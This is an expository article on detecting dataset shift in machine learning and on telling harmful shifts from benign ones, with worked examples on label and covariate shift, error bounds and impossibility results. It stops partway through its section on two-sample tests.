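# Dataset shift: detecting it and telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

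## What dataset shift is and when it raises a model's error

Dataset shift, also called distribution shift, is a difference between the distribution of the data used to train or test a machine-learning model and the distribution of the data it receives in use. For example, a hospital may use a diagnostic model trained on another hospital's younger patients, and a spam filter trained on last year's mail receives this year's. The usual estimates of a model's accuracy assume that the two distributions are the same, but in practice they seldom match exactly. Some shifts leave a model's error unchanged or even lower it, while others raise it sharply, so anyone responsible for a deployed model needs to know both whether the data have changed and whether the change is harmful.

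Statisticians and machine-learning researchers wrote about biased samples and drifting populations long before they shared a name for the problem. The term "dataset shift" comes from a 2009 book of that title edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, but the vocabulary still varied for some time afterward. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) listed six other names for the same idea, including "changing environments" and "fracture points".

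### Distributions, loss and risk

Let x be the inputs to a model (also called features or covariates), such as the pixels of an image or the results of a blood test. Let y be the label the model must predict, such as the object in the image or the patient's disease. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of input and label. The training and reference data come from the source distribution, P_S(x, y), and the data the model receives in use come from the target distribution, P_T(x, y). *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses this setup and treats the label as random even when the input is known. This allows for the fact that two patients with identical test results can have different diseases, as well as for labelling errors and causes that the records omit.

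A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on how bad it is for a model f to output f(x) when the label is y. The commonest choice in classification, the 0–1 loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a model is its expected loss:

R_S(f) = E_S[ℓ(f(X), Y)] on the source, and R_T(f) = E_T[ℓ(f(X), Y)] on the target.

Under the 0–1 loss, the risk is the error rate. Dataset shift means that the source and target distributions differ, P_S(x, y) ≠ P_T(x, y). If the two distributions are equal, any fixed model has the same risk under both. The risks can also be equal when the distributions differ, because the risk is a single average over the joint distribution, and many changes to the distribution leave that average unchanged. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore classify shifts by their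 effect on risk. A shift is harmful if R_T(f) > R_S(f) + ε_tol, where the user fixes the tolerance ε_tol in advance. Every other shift is benign, including one that lowers the risk.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The product rule of probability gives two ways to write the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y).

The common types of shift come from changing one factor and holding the other still.

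In covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, so P(x) changes, but the distribution of y for a given input, P(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when brightness and contrast are different.

In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) does not. For example, a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. The older name for label shift is prior probability shift.

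Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, so that the same input has a different correct label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) points to classes whose definition depends on a frame of reference. "High income" would be such a class, because its threshold moves with wages and a salary that once qualified no longer does.

These definitions use different factorisations, and a shift that is simple in one can look complicated in the other. Label shift is the case to watch. If the shares of the labels change while each label keeps its own distribution of inputs, then P(x) generally changes, since it is a mixture of those distributions, and P(y|x) changes too. For two classes, Bayes' rule gives

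target odds of class 1 at x = source odds of class 1 at x × (w₁ / w₀), where w_y = P_T(y) / P_S(y).

Suppose the share of class 1 falls from 0.7 to 0.3. Then w₁/w₀ = (0.3/0.7) / (0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.18. An input with a 50% chance of belonging to class 1 on the source has about a 16% chance on the target. Someone who looked only at P(y|x) would call this a concept shift, although only the class frequencies have changed.

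Real changes may not fit any of these types. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, studies a broader family in which the ratio P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y) is a function of x multiplied by a function of y. This family includes covariate shift, where only the function of x varies, and label shift, where only the function of y varies. Tasche shows that unlabelled target data do not fully determine a shift of this kind without further assumptions. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) instead divides the input features into two groups and lets the label probabilities conditional on one group change.

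### The causal reading

In a 2009 account that later authors adopted, Storkey used the direction of causation in a problem to explain which type of shift to expect: covariate shift when the inputs cause the label, and prior probability shift when the label causes the inputs.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) sets out the reasoning. Let C be a cause and E its effect, with E = φ(C, N), where φ is a mechanism and N is noise independent of C. The key assumption is that the mechanism, P(E|C), carries no information about the distribution of the cause, P(C), and vice versa, so a change in one is no reason to think the other has changed. This is plausible for a natural mechanism that works the same way whatever its input. In the paper's example, predicting splicing patterns from genomic sequences, the basic splicing machinery may be much the same across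 species even though the statistics of the sequences differ.

The assumption holds only from cause to effect. In the other direction, P(E) and P(C|E) both depend on P(C) and P(E|C), so a change in either P(C) or P(E|C) will usually alter both P(E) and P(C|E).

When the inputs cause the label, P(y|x) is the mechanism, and a change in P(x), called covariate shift, should not change it. When the label causes the inputs, P(x|y) is the mechanism, and a change in P(y), called label shift, should not change it. Schölkopf and colleagues call prediction in the second setting anticausal, and it is common. For example, someone's intention to write a 7 causes a hand movement that produces an image, and a classifier has to recover the intention from that image. In the later *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf recalls that the group set out to study classifiers built on causal features and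 then noticed that many classifiers were solving anticausal problems.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues also include causal direction in their definitions. They say covariate shift can occur only when inputs cause labels, and prior probability shift only when labels cause inputs. Their example of labels causing inputs is medical diagnosis, since the disease produces the symptoms. Their example of inputs causing labels is credit card fraud, where they argue that the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. The fraud example is debatable, because a thief with a stolen card spends differently as a result of being a thief, and on this view the label causes the inputs.

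The causal reading is a useful guide, but its assumptions may fail. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that cause and effect share no unobserved common cause. They acknowledge cases from Storkey in which P(C) and P(E|C) both change, for example when the data set contains only cases with a certain common effect of C and E. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of an epidemic, in which the prevalence of a disease changes and its symptoms may change too, through mutations or partly effective vaccines. If both change, neither covariate shift nor label shift describes the shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered such double changes rarer than the simple types, though they gave no count, and thought them impossible to solve at the time.

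Tasche notes that someone who sees only the features of the target cases, without labels, cannot know in advance whether covariate or label shift has occurred, and that models built on the two assumptions tend to give conspicuously different estimates. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) also calls the covariate shift assumption untestable and observes that it contains causal assumptions, whether or not its users state them. Methods that estimate error by assuming one type of shift therefore rely on an assumption that cannot be checked without labels.

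### Names that clash

The equations matter more than the names, because authors use the names in incompatible ways. Most define covariate shift as a change in P(x) with P(y|x) fixed. But Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected several definitions, including one by Cieslak and Chawla that is nearly the opposite, in which covariate shift occurs when P(y|x) changes. Another paper contained two definitions that were not equivalent. "Population drift" has also been used to mean covariate shift, although a population can change in ways that also affect the labels.

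Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardize the terminology, but their own usage is inconsistent. In the body of their paper they define prior probability shift as a change in P(y) with P(x|y) fixed, but in the closing list they write P(y|x) instead, presumably by mistake. The list also reserves "dataset shift" for whatever falls outside the named types, whereas their formal definition covers any difference between the joint distributions. Later authors such as Tasche follow the formal definition.

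Concept shift, or concept drift, has a narrow and a broad sense. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* counts a change in P(y|x) as concept shift only if P(x) stays the same, and so do Moreno-Torres and colleagues for problems in which inputs cause labels. In the broad sense, any change in the relation between inputs and labels qualifies, whether or not P(x) also changes. The meaning of "label shift" varies too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the usual definition but illustrates it with the arrival of a new class. A class absent from the source has no source distribution of inputs to preserve, so the usual equations and the methods that rely on them do not cover this case.

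### Where shifts come from

One common cause is a training sample that does not represent the population. Let s = 1 if a case enters the sample and s = 0 if it does not. If the target is the full population, then

P_S(x, y) = P(s = 1 | x, y) P_T(x, y) / P(s = 1).

When every case has the same chance of selection, the extra terms cancel and there is no shift. When the chance depends only on x, P(y|x) stays the same and the result is covariate shift. When it depends only on y, P(x|y) stays the same and the result is label shift. This happens when collectors save resources by keeping only some cases of one class. For example, if class 1 has a population share of 0.3, a sample that keeps all of its cases and about 18% of the cases of class 0 gives class 1 a training share of 0.7. When selection depends on both x and y, any type of shift can result.

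Moreno-Torres and colleagues draw examples from surveys and credit scoring. Researchers can reach students at their own university more easily than prisoners, and a lender learns who defaults only among the applicants it approved. If a strict rule rejected every applicant of some kind, the training data contain no outcomes for that kind, and reweighting the remaining cases cannot supply those outcomes. Selection cannot explain some covariate shifts, because it can remove cases from a population but cannot add inputs to the sample that the population lacks.

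Another cause is change in the population itself. The same terrain looks different in satellite images from season to season, and the mix of likely customers for a mailing differs from city to city. Spammers and network intruders are a special case because they study the classifier and change their behaviour to evade it, so the shift can take any form that helps them.

The third cause is a difference in how data are measured and recorded. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe classifiers that worked on data from one biological laboratory but failed on data from another. They also describe an approach that corrected the difference by transforming one laboratory's data.

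Population shift is dataset shift caused by a change in the people, objects or cases to which someone applies the model. It differs from a change in how those cases are recorded. If u is the case itself and x = m(u) is the record of it, population shift is a change in the distribution of u and y, while a recording change is a change in m. The two can look alike in the data. Suppose a hospital's laboratory begins to report blood glucose in millimoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. Every value drops by a factor of about 18, so the distribution of x changes greatly, yet the patients are the same. P(y|x) also changes on the recorded scale, because a reading of 10 now indicates a different glucose level. The remedy is to convert the units. Retraining on the new records might also work, but it is unnecessary because the conversion factor is known. A real influx of diabetic patients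 would be a population shift and would need a different remedy.

A change in how data are recorded can do serious harm even when it looks trivial. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and ran it on altered copies of the test images that showed the same digits. The alterations included motion blur and a zigzag line across the image, but only moving the digit within the frame, arguably the mildest alteration to a human eye, was consistently harmful. This held for all five networks they trained as a check.

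### One label shift and two models

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that, for raising alarms, the distinction between harmful and benign shifts matters more than the distinction between covariate and label shifts. They illustrate this with two classes of points in a plane. Each class follows a normal distribution with identity covariance, meaning that the two coordinates vary independently with variance 1. Class 0 is centred at (−a, 0) and class 1 at (a, 0). The share of class 1, π, is 0.7 on the source and 0.3 on the target. The distribution within each class stays the same, so this is a pure label shift.

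The classifier remains fixed at the rule with the lowest possible error on the source. That rule chooses class 1 wherever 0.7 times the density of class 1 exceeds 0.3 times the density of class 0. After taking logarithms and cancelling equal terms, only the first coordinate x₁ is left:

choose class 1 if x₁ > b, where b = −log(0.7/0.3) / (2a) ≈ −0.42/a.

The boundary lies left of the middle because class 1 is commoner on the source. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the rule errs on a fraction e₁ = Φ(b − a) of class 1 and a fraction e₀ = Φ(−a − b) of class 0. The overall error is π e₁ + (1 − π) e₀. Putting in the numbers for two values of a gives:

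| Class centres | Boundary b | Error within class 1 | Error within class 0 | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | −0.21 | 1.3% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| ±1 | −0.42 | 7.7% | 28.2% | 13.9% | 22.1% |

The shift is the same in both rows, but it raises the error by less than one percentage point with centres at ±2 and by more than eight with centres at ±1. If the tolerance is five points, the shift is benign for the first model and harmful for the second.

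The reason is visible in the formula for the change in risk:

R_T − R_S = (π_T − π_S)(e₁ − e₀).

Label shift changes how common each class is, so it affects a model's overall error only if the error rate differs between classes. When the classes form well-separated clusters, both error rates are small and the shift has little effect. When the clusters overlap, the rule that minimizes error on the source data does so at the expense of accuracy on the rarer class, so error rises when the shift makes that class the more common one.

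The error also depends on the direction of the shift. If the share of class 1 rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the error of the second model would fall to 9.8%. If the classes had been equally common on the source, the boundary would lie at zero, e₁ would equal e₀, and no change in the shares could alter the error. The extra error in the table is avoidable. The target problem is a mirror image of the source problem, so moving the boundary from −0.42 to 0.42 would bring the second model back to 13.9%.

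### When the inputs or the concept change

A similar formula covers covariate shift. Let r(x) be the expected loss of the model at input x. Since P(y|x) does not change, neither does r(x), and

R_T − R_S = ∫ (P_T(x) − P_S(x)) r(x) dx.

A model's error rises if the inputs move toward regions where it often errs, and falls if they move away from them. In a simple example, there is a single input x, and the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−x/0.2)), which climbs steeply from near 0 to near 1 around x = 0. Half the inputs come from a normal distribution with variance 0.5 centred at −1, and half from one centred at 1. The best rule chooses class 1 for positive x and errs on about 6.2% of cases. If the centres move out to −2 and 2, the input distribution changes greatly, but the same rule errs on only about 0.5% of cases because fewer inputs land near zero, where the label is uncertain.

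Moreno-Torres and colleagues use these distributions in the opposite order, with centres that move inwards from ±2 to ±1. The error rises from 0.5% to 6.2%, although the classifier is still the best one possible. The new cases are harder, and retraining on the same input would not reduce the error. Covariate shift cannot move the optimal boundary under the 0–1 loss, because the best answer at x depends only on P(y|x). The paper presents an example in which it supposedly does, but there the cluster of one class moves, which changes P(y|x), so the shift is not covariate shift by the paper's own definition.

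Covariate shift can expose a model that was never right outside the region it learned from. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that a model may not be stable even when P(y|x) is, because learning from finite data may favour a simple function that fits well only where the source inputs were plentiful. Podkopaev and Ramdas construct such a case. Half the points lie near the origin and half near a circle of radius 1 around it, and the label depends only on the distance from the origin. In the source data, the outer points occupy just a third of the circle, all on the right-hand side, so a straight line separates the classes almost perfectly. In the target data, they occupy the full circle, most of which lies on the wrong side of that line. Retraining would help here only if the developer also chose a type of model that can represent a curved boundary.

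Concept shift can raise a model's error without any change in the distribution of the inputs x. In another example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the inputs keep their two clusters at −2 and 2, but class 1, which used to occupy the positive side, now occupies a band around zero with class 0 on both sides. Because this arrangement is symmetrical, the error of the old rule, which chooses class 1 for positive x, rises from about 0.5% to exactly 50%.

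### A shifted distribution and a single odd input

Shift is a property of distributions, while an outlier is a single input that is very improbable under the source distribution. Research on out-of-distribution detection often concerns whether an individual input is too unlike the training data for the model to handle.

Odd inputs and dataset shift can each occur without the other. An unshifted source produces odd inputs at a steady rate. In the two-class example with centres at ±2, about 0.135% of points, or 13 to 14 in every 10,000, fall more than five units from zero on the first axis. The rate is still 0.135% after the share of class 1 drops to 0.3, because both clusters have the same proportion of points that far out. A detector that flagged these points would therefore flag them at the same rate before and after the shift. Detecting this shift takes many points, because only the class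 proportions differ and any single target point could pass for an ordinary source point. One photograph with a finger over the lens is odd, but it gives little reason to expect that the next thousand will be, though if the finger stays there, the distribution has shifted.

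## Deciding what counts as harm and which data can show it

A shift is harmful if R_T(f) > R_S(f) + ε_tol, but the user must choose the loss that defines the risk, the baseline to compare it with, the size of the tolerance, the period to average over and the cases to include. The same shift can be harmful under one set of choices and benign under another, so the user must make them before running any test.

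### The loss

The error rate counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes often do more harm than others. In the two-class example with centres at ±1, the error rate rose from 13.9% to 22.1% when the share of class 1 fell from 0.7 to 0.3. Suppose class 1 is a disease and a missed case does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the shift reduces the average harm per patient from about 0.6 to about 0.4 even though the error rate rises, because there are fewer sick patients to miss.

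For models that output probabilities, calibration may matter more than accuracy. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 90% of the cases it gives a probability of 0.9 should turn out positive. Suppose a model gives half its cases a probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.9, and both match the true rates. If the true rates of the two halves then swap, the model still predicts "positive" every time and is still right 75% of the time, but its probabilities are misleading. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), rises from 0.165 to 0.255.

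Other models output a set of labels or an interval that should contain the true answer with a stated probability, such as 90%. The usual loss is 1 when the set or interval misses the answer and 0 otherwise. This loss measures only coverage, and a set containing every label never misses, so the size of the sets needs to be measured too.

Podkopaev and Ramdas require only that the loss have a finite upper limit. With an unbounded loss, such as the logarithmic loss, a very rare case can add any amount to the risk, so without further assumptions we can't use a sample to limit how far the observed average loss is from the true average. In regression, squared error is bounded only if the quantity being predicted is bounded. They consider that assumption reasonable for rainfall but perhaps not for financial losses.

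### The reference level and the tolerance

Harm is usually judged against the source risk, which the developer estimates on labelled source data held out from training. This comparison makes sense only if the model was good enough to begin with. The alternative is a fixed limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of a warning when accuracy drops below 80%, instead of when it drops five points below its earlier level. A fixed limit also avoids the uncertainty in the source estimate. With 1,000 labelled source cases, the true source error could be up to 4.3 points above the observed error under a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) at 97.5% confidence.

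The tolerance can be absolute, as in the definition above, or relative, with harm defined as R_T(f) > (1 + ε_tol) R_S(f). For a model with a source error of 2%, an absolute tolerance of five points permits an error of 7%, which is three and a half times as many mistakes. A relative tolerance of 10% permits an error of only 2.2%, and detecting such a small increase would take very many labels. At a source error of 20%, the same two tolerances permit errors of 25% and 22%.

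None of these definitions depends on why the risk rose, so a shift towards harder cases counts as harmful even if retraining cannot help.

### Current risk and the average since launch

Data in use often drift gradually, so the risk may differ from day to day. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore also test the running risk, which is the average since monitoring began:

R̄_t = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_t) / t.

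*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity for batches of data. The running risk uses every label collected but is slow to reflect recent harm.

Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for 300 days and 30% from then on, with the same number of cases each day. The tolerance is five points. The current risk exceeds 15% on the first bad day. After d bad days, the running risk is

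10% + 20% × d / (300 + d),

which exceeds 15% only when d is greater than 100. This delay would occur even if the monitor knew each day's risk exactly. It also grows with the age of the deployment, since after only 30 good days the running risk would have passed the limit in 11 days. If someone fixed the fault after 60 bad days, the running risk would peak at 13.3% and the episode would never count as harmful. The average is slow to recover too. After 150 bad days and a complete repair, it would take another 150 days to come back down to 15%.

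The current risk, by contrast, is hard to estimate precisely. With 50 labels a day and an error rate of 10%, the standard error of one day's estimate is about four points, nearly as large as the tolerance. A moving average over the last 30 days is a compromise. Its standard error is under one point, and in the example the average passes 15% on the eighth bad day.

### Harm to a subgroup

The overall risk is the average of the subgroup risks, weighted by each group's share of the cases. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the cases and group B 10%, and the error rate is 10% in both. After a shift, the error rate falls to 8% in group A and rises to 28% in group B. The overall error rate is still 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 28% = 10%, although the rate in group B has nearly tripled.

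Small groups can fare even worse without changing the verdict. If a group makes up 4% of cases and nothing else changes, the model could become wrong about every member and the overall error would rise by at most four percentage points, which is within a tolerance of five. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) cite a finding by Habib and colleagues that sepsis prediction models in use can be miscalibrated for large groups of patients.

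The overall error can also rise when no group is worse off. If the error stays at 5% in group A and 25% in group B, but group B grows from 10% to 40% of cases, the overall error rises from 7% to 13%. Only the separate group figures show that the change in the mix of cases caused the rise.

Monitoring subgroups requires a record of who belongs to which group and enough labels in each. It also makes false alarms more likely. With twenty independent tests, each with a false alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. It is therefore best to name the groups in advance and divide the permitted false alarm rate among them.

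### Two targets that no test on the inputs can separate

Measuring any of these losses directly requires true labels, which may arrive late or not at all. Inputs are available for every prediction, and they show changes in P(x) and in anything computed from x, such as the model's outputs and its confidence. But the risk also depends on the target's P(y|x), which the inputs do not show.

A model can have very different error rates on two targets with the same input distribution. This can happen with any input distribution and any rule g(x) that labels each input 0 or 1. If the correct label is g(x) in target A and 1 − g(x) in target B, a model with a 5% error rate on A has a 95% error rate on B.

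Let target A be identical to the source, so that there is no shift at all. A test without target labels can use only the labelled source data, the target inputs and perhaps some random numbers of its own. All of these have the same distribution whether the target is A or B, so

probability of an alarm on A = probability of an alarm on B.

A test with a 5% false alarm rate on target A therefore has 5% power on target B, regardless of the statistic or the number of inputs. The true error rates are 90 points apart, so any single estimate of the error must be at least 45 points off for one of the two targets. If true labels were available for three randomly chosen inputs, a monitor could pick target A when the model got at least two right and target B otherwise, and it would be correct more than 99% of the time.

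A complete reversal of the labels is unlikely, but smaller changes are just as invisible in the inputs. Suppose a medical body revises the definition of a disease, and this reverses the correct label for 10% of patients, all of whom the model used to classify correctly. The error rate rises by ten percentage points while the inputs stay the same.

Ginsberg and colleagues write that covariate shift is the only type of shift one can identify without labels. But a change in P(x) does not prove covariate shift, since label shift usually changes P(x) too.

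### How far a shift can move the risk

Although a shift's size does not determine its harm, it does limit it. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If p_S and p_T are the densities of the source and target,

TV(P_S, P_T) = ½ Σ_y ∫ |p_T(x, y) − p_S(x, y)| dx.

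For a loss between 0 and 1, the change in risk is

R_T − R_S = Σ_y ∫ ℓ(f(x), y) (p_T(x, y) − p_S(x, y)) dx.

Where p_T is larger than p_S, the loss is at most 1, so the contribution is at most p_T − p_S. Everywhere else the contribution is zero or negative. The whole sum is therefore no greater than the total amount by which p_T exceeds p_S. Because both densities add up to 1, this excess equals the total shortfall elsewhere, and each is half of the absolute difference, which is the total variation distance. Swapping source and target gives the same limit on a fall in risk, so

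|R_T − R_S| ≤ TV(P_S, P_T).

This is a distance between joint distributions, and measuring it would require labels. Under covariate shift, however, p_T(x, y) − p_S(x, y) = P(y|x) (p_T(x) − p_S(x)). Summing over y removes the factor P(y|x), since the label probabilities add to 1, and leaves the total variation distance between the input distributions. That distance alone limits the change in risk. If it is 0.03, the error of any classifier changes by at most three percentage points, so the shift is benign if the tolerance is five points.

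The guarantee no longer holds without the covariate shift assumption. The distance between the input distributions is never greater than the distance between the joint distributions, but it can be much smaller. For targets A and B above, the distance is 0 between the input distributions and 1 between the joint distributions.

A large distance, on the other hand, does not show that a shift is harmful. In the earlier covariate shift example, where two clusters of inputs moved from ±1 to ±2, the distance between the input distributions is about 0.52. The limit therefore allows the error to rise by up to 52 points, but the error fell from 6.2% to 0.5%. For the label shift from 0.7 to 0.3, the distance between the joint distributions is 0.4, but the error rose by less than one point for one model and about eight for the other. The error would rise by the full 40 points only for a model that was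 always right about class 1 and always wrong about class 0.

### The domain adaptation bound

The total variation distance is hard to use because no method can estimate it accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions. With continuous inputs, for example, two samples from the same distribution normally share no points. The event "x is one of the points in the target sample" then has a frequency of 1 in the target sample and 0 in the other, so a naive estimate of the distance is 1 even though the true distance is 0.

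Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced it with a distance that considers only the events that matter to a given class of classifiers, H, such as all linear classifiers. For each pair of classifiers h and h′ in H, there is a region of inputs on which the two disagree. The distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the source and target give to any such region:

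d_HΔH = 2 sup |P_S(h(x) ≠ h′(x)) − P_T(h(x) ≠ h′(x))|, over all h and h′ in H.

It belongs to a family of measures that Kifer and colleagues introduced in 2004 for detecting changes in data streams, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) recounts. The bound concerns two-class problems and the 0–1 loss. Given m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every classifier h in H at once:

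R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d̂_HΔH + 4 √((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m) + λ.

| Term | Meaning | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| R_S(h) | Error of the classifier on the source | Labelled source data |
| ½ d̂_HΔH | Half the distance, as measured on the two samples | Unlabelled inputs from both |
| Square-root term | Allowance for chance, where d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way | Sample sizes only |
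| λ | Lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves | Labelled source and target data |

The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. By the definition of the distance, that rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus half the distance. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors, because when two classifiers give different answers to a two-class question, one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives R_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ, and the square-root term accounts for the difference between the true distance and the measured distance.

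The bound holds without assuming covariate shift. Its λ term covers everything that cannot be learned from the inputs, and it is small only if some classifier in H does well on both source and target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that estimating λ requires target labels, and that anyone with enough of them would not need to adapt a source classifier. The same applies to monitoring, since anyone with those labels could measure the model's error directly.

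The experiments used Amazon reviews of five types of product, with linear classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Each type had 1,600 labelled and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews. With 1,600 word features, d is 1,601, and for 5,000 unlabelled reviews and δ = 0.05 the square-root term alone is about 9.7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless at this scale. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take more than 400 million unlabelled reviews of each type. The authors acknowledged that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers and used the experiments to check the general pattern.

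For this they trained a domain classifier, a model that tells source inputs from target inputs. If it misclassifies a fraction e of the inputs in two equally large samples, the estimated distance is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 for a classifier that does no better than guessing and 2 for a perfect one. With apparel reviews as the target, more distant sources led to higher error. But with books or DVDs as the source, the distance term alone was well above ½, the error rate of random guessing. The procedure also tends to underestimate the distance, because a better domain classifier might exist and the regions of disagreement can have shapes that a linear classifier can't draw. The bound is only guaranteed to hold with a value at least as large as the true distance. The ranking of sources is useful evidence, but it comes from one target and one task, where λ was small.

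### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines whether a better algorithm could do without one of these terms, especially if covariate shift holds. The learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs and must produce a classifier for the target. It succeeds if, with high probability, the classifier's target error is close to that of the best classifier in H. The sample sizes may depend on the required accuracy but not on the particular source and target. The paper considers three assumptions: a small distance d_HΔH, a small λ, and covariate shift.

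Covariate shift is not enough when combined with either a small distance or a small λ alone. In both cases, for any learner and any sample sizes, some source and target satisfy the two assumptions but give the learner at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more. The result for a small distance applies to any H of finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs. The result for a small λ requires H to contain a simple nested family of classifiers, as thresholds on a line and linear classifiers do. A small distance and a small λ together are enough for ordinary training on the source to work, even without covariate shift.

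A small distance is easy to construct. Suppose 2,000 points lie along a line. The source inputs are the odd-numbered points, all with label 0. The target inputs are the even-numbered points, with labels that are either all 0 or all 1. If H consists of thresholds, two classifiers disagree on an interval. Any interval contains almost equally many odd and even points, so the distance is at most 0.002. The covariate shift assumption also holds, because the source and target share no inputs on which their label probabilities could differ. Yet the data don't show which labels the target has, and any classifier's error rates on the two versions of the target add up to 100%. The total variation distance between the input distributions is 1, so the earlier limit still holds but doesn't rule out any error rate.

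For a small λ, the target inputs all come from a short stretch of the line that contains few of the source inputs. Suppose the source inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 elsewhere, and the target inputs all lie between 0.95 and 1. The best threshold on the source predicts 1 below 0.85 and 0 above it, with an error of 5%. Its error on the target is 100% if the labels there are all 1, and 0% if they are all 0. Reweighting the source data to resemble the target leads to a classifier that predicts 1 there instead, which swaps these two errors. If the target labels are all 0, this example violates the covariate shift assumption, because the source has label 1 on the same stretch. The proof avoids this problem by interleaving source and target points there, as in the previous example.

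These theorems are about learning a classifier, but the same pairs of targets also make a monitor fail. A model that always predicts 0 is always right on one version of the even-numbered points and always wrong on the other, so any estimate of its error made without target labels is off by at least 50 percentage points for one of the versions.

These are worst-case results, and they do not imply that adaptation or monitoring usually fails. The even-numbered points would pose no difficulty if nearby inputs tended to have the same label, which is often plausible. The covariate shift assumption is also much more useful when inputs repeat. If a model uses only age band and sex, and the labelled source data contain plenty of cases of every combination, the error rate for each combination carries over to the target and only the mix of combinations needs adjusting. Images and free text rarely repeat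 exactly. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the total number of samples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also identify settings in which most of those samples can be unlabelled target inputs, so unlabelled target data can help once the assumptions hold.

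### Naming the assumption

Any estimate of harm without target labels therefore relies on an assumption about those labels. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for learning, where target accuracy cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions but can be with well-chosen ones. The assumption may be that P(y|x) is unchanged and the source covers the target inputs, that P(x|y) is unchanged, or that the model's predicted probabilities are still calibrated. Zhang and colleagues caution that such calibration assumptions are difficult to validate.

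The meaning of "harmful" can depend on what is assumed about the shift. Ginsberg and colleagues call a covariate shift harmful when one can no longer assume that the model generalizes to the new inputs. The error rate can stay the same under such a shift, so detecting one is a reason to obtain labels but doesn't yet show that risk has increased.

A report from a label-free monitor should include the assumption behind its result, for example "the error rate is about 7%, provided the probability of each label given the input has not changed". Knowing how the data arise may support the assumption, and a small random sample of target labels can refute it. If the true error rate were 7%, the chance of finding 20 or more mistakes in such a sample of 100 cases would be less than 1 in 10,000.

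## Testing whether a batch of data has shifted

A common first check on a deployed model compares a recent batch of inputs, such as last week's, with a reference sample from the source. This check needs no labels. A two-sample test formalizes the comparison, with the null hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution, P_S(x) = P_T(x). The test computes a statistic that tends to grow as the samples differ more, and a p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. It flags a shift when the p-value falls below a significance level α, the false alarm rate that the user accepts. With α = 0.05, the test flags about one in twenty unshifted batches.

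*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) divides testing for shift into four choices: how to represent each input, which test to run, whether to test the dimensions of the representation together or one at a time, and how to combine separate results. It became a common benchmark, and later researchers often reuse its procedure or dispute its ranking of methods.

### The reference sample

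The reference sample should consist of source cases that the developer did not use for training. A model is usually more confident on its own training cases than on new ones, so a test comparing its outputs on the two could report a shift when there is none. Rabanser and colleagues fitted their models on the training set and compared the validation set with the test set. The reference should also cover the ordinary variation in the data. If it contains only weekday patients, every weekend batch will look shifted.

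The tests below assume that cases are independent. The mammograms in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) come in sets of four per examination. Images of the same patient resemble each other, so 250 examinations carry less information than 1,000 unrelated images. A test that treats all 1,000 images as independent will underestimate chance variation and raise too many false alarms. The researchers therefore sampled and shuffled whole examinations rather than individual images.

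### Tests on one number or category at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of a single number, such as a patient's age or one output of a model. Let F̂_S(z) be the fraction of the reference sample at or below z, and F̂_T(z) the same fraction of the new batch. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

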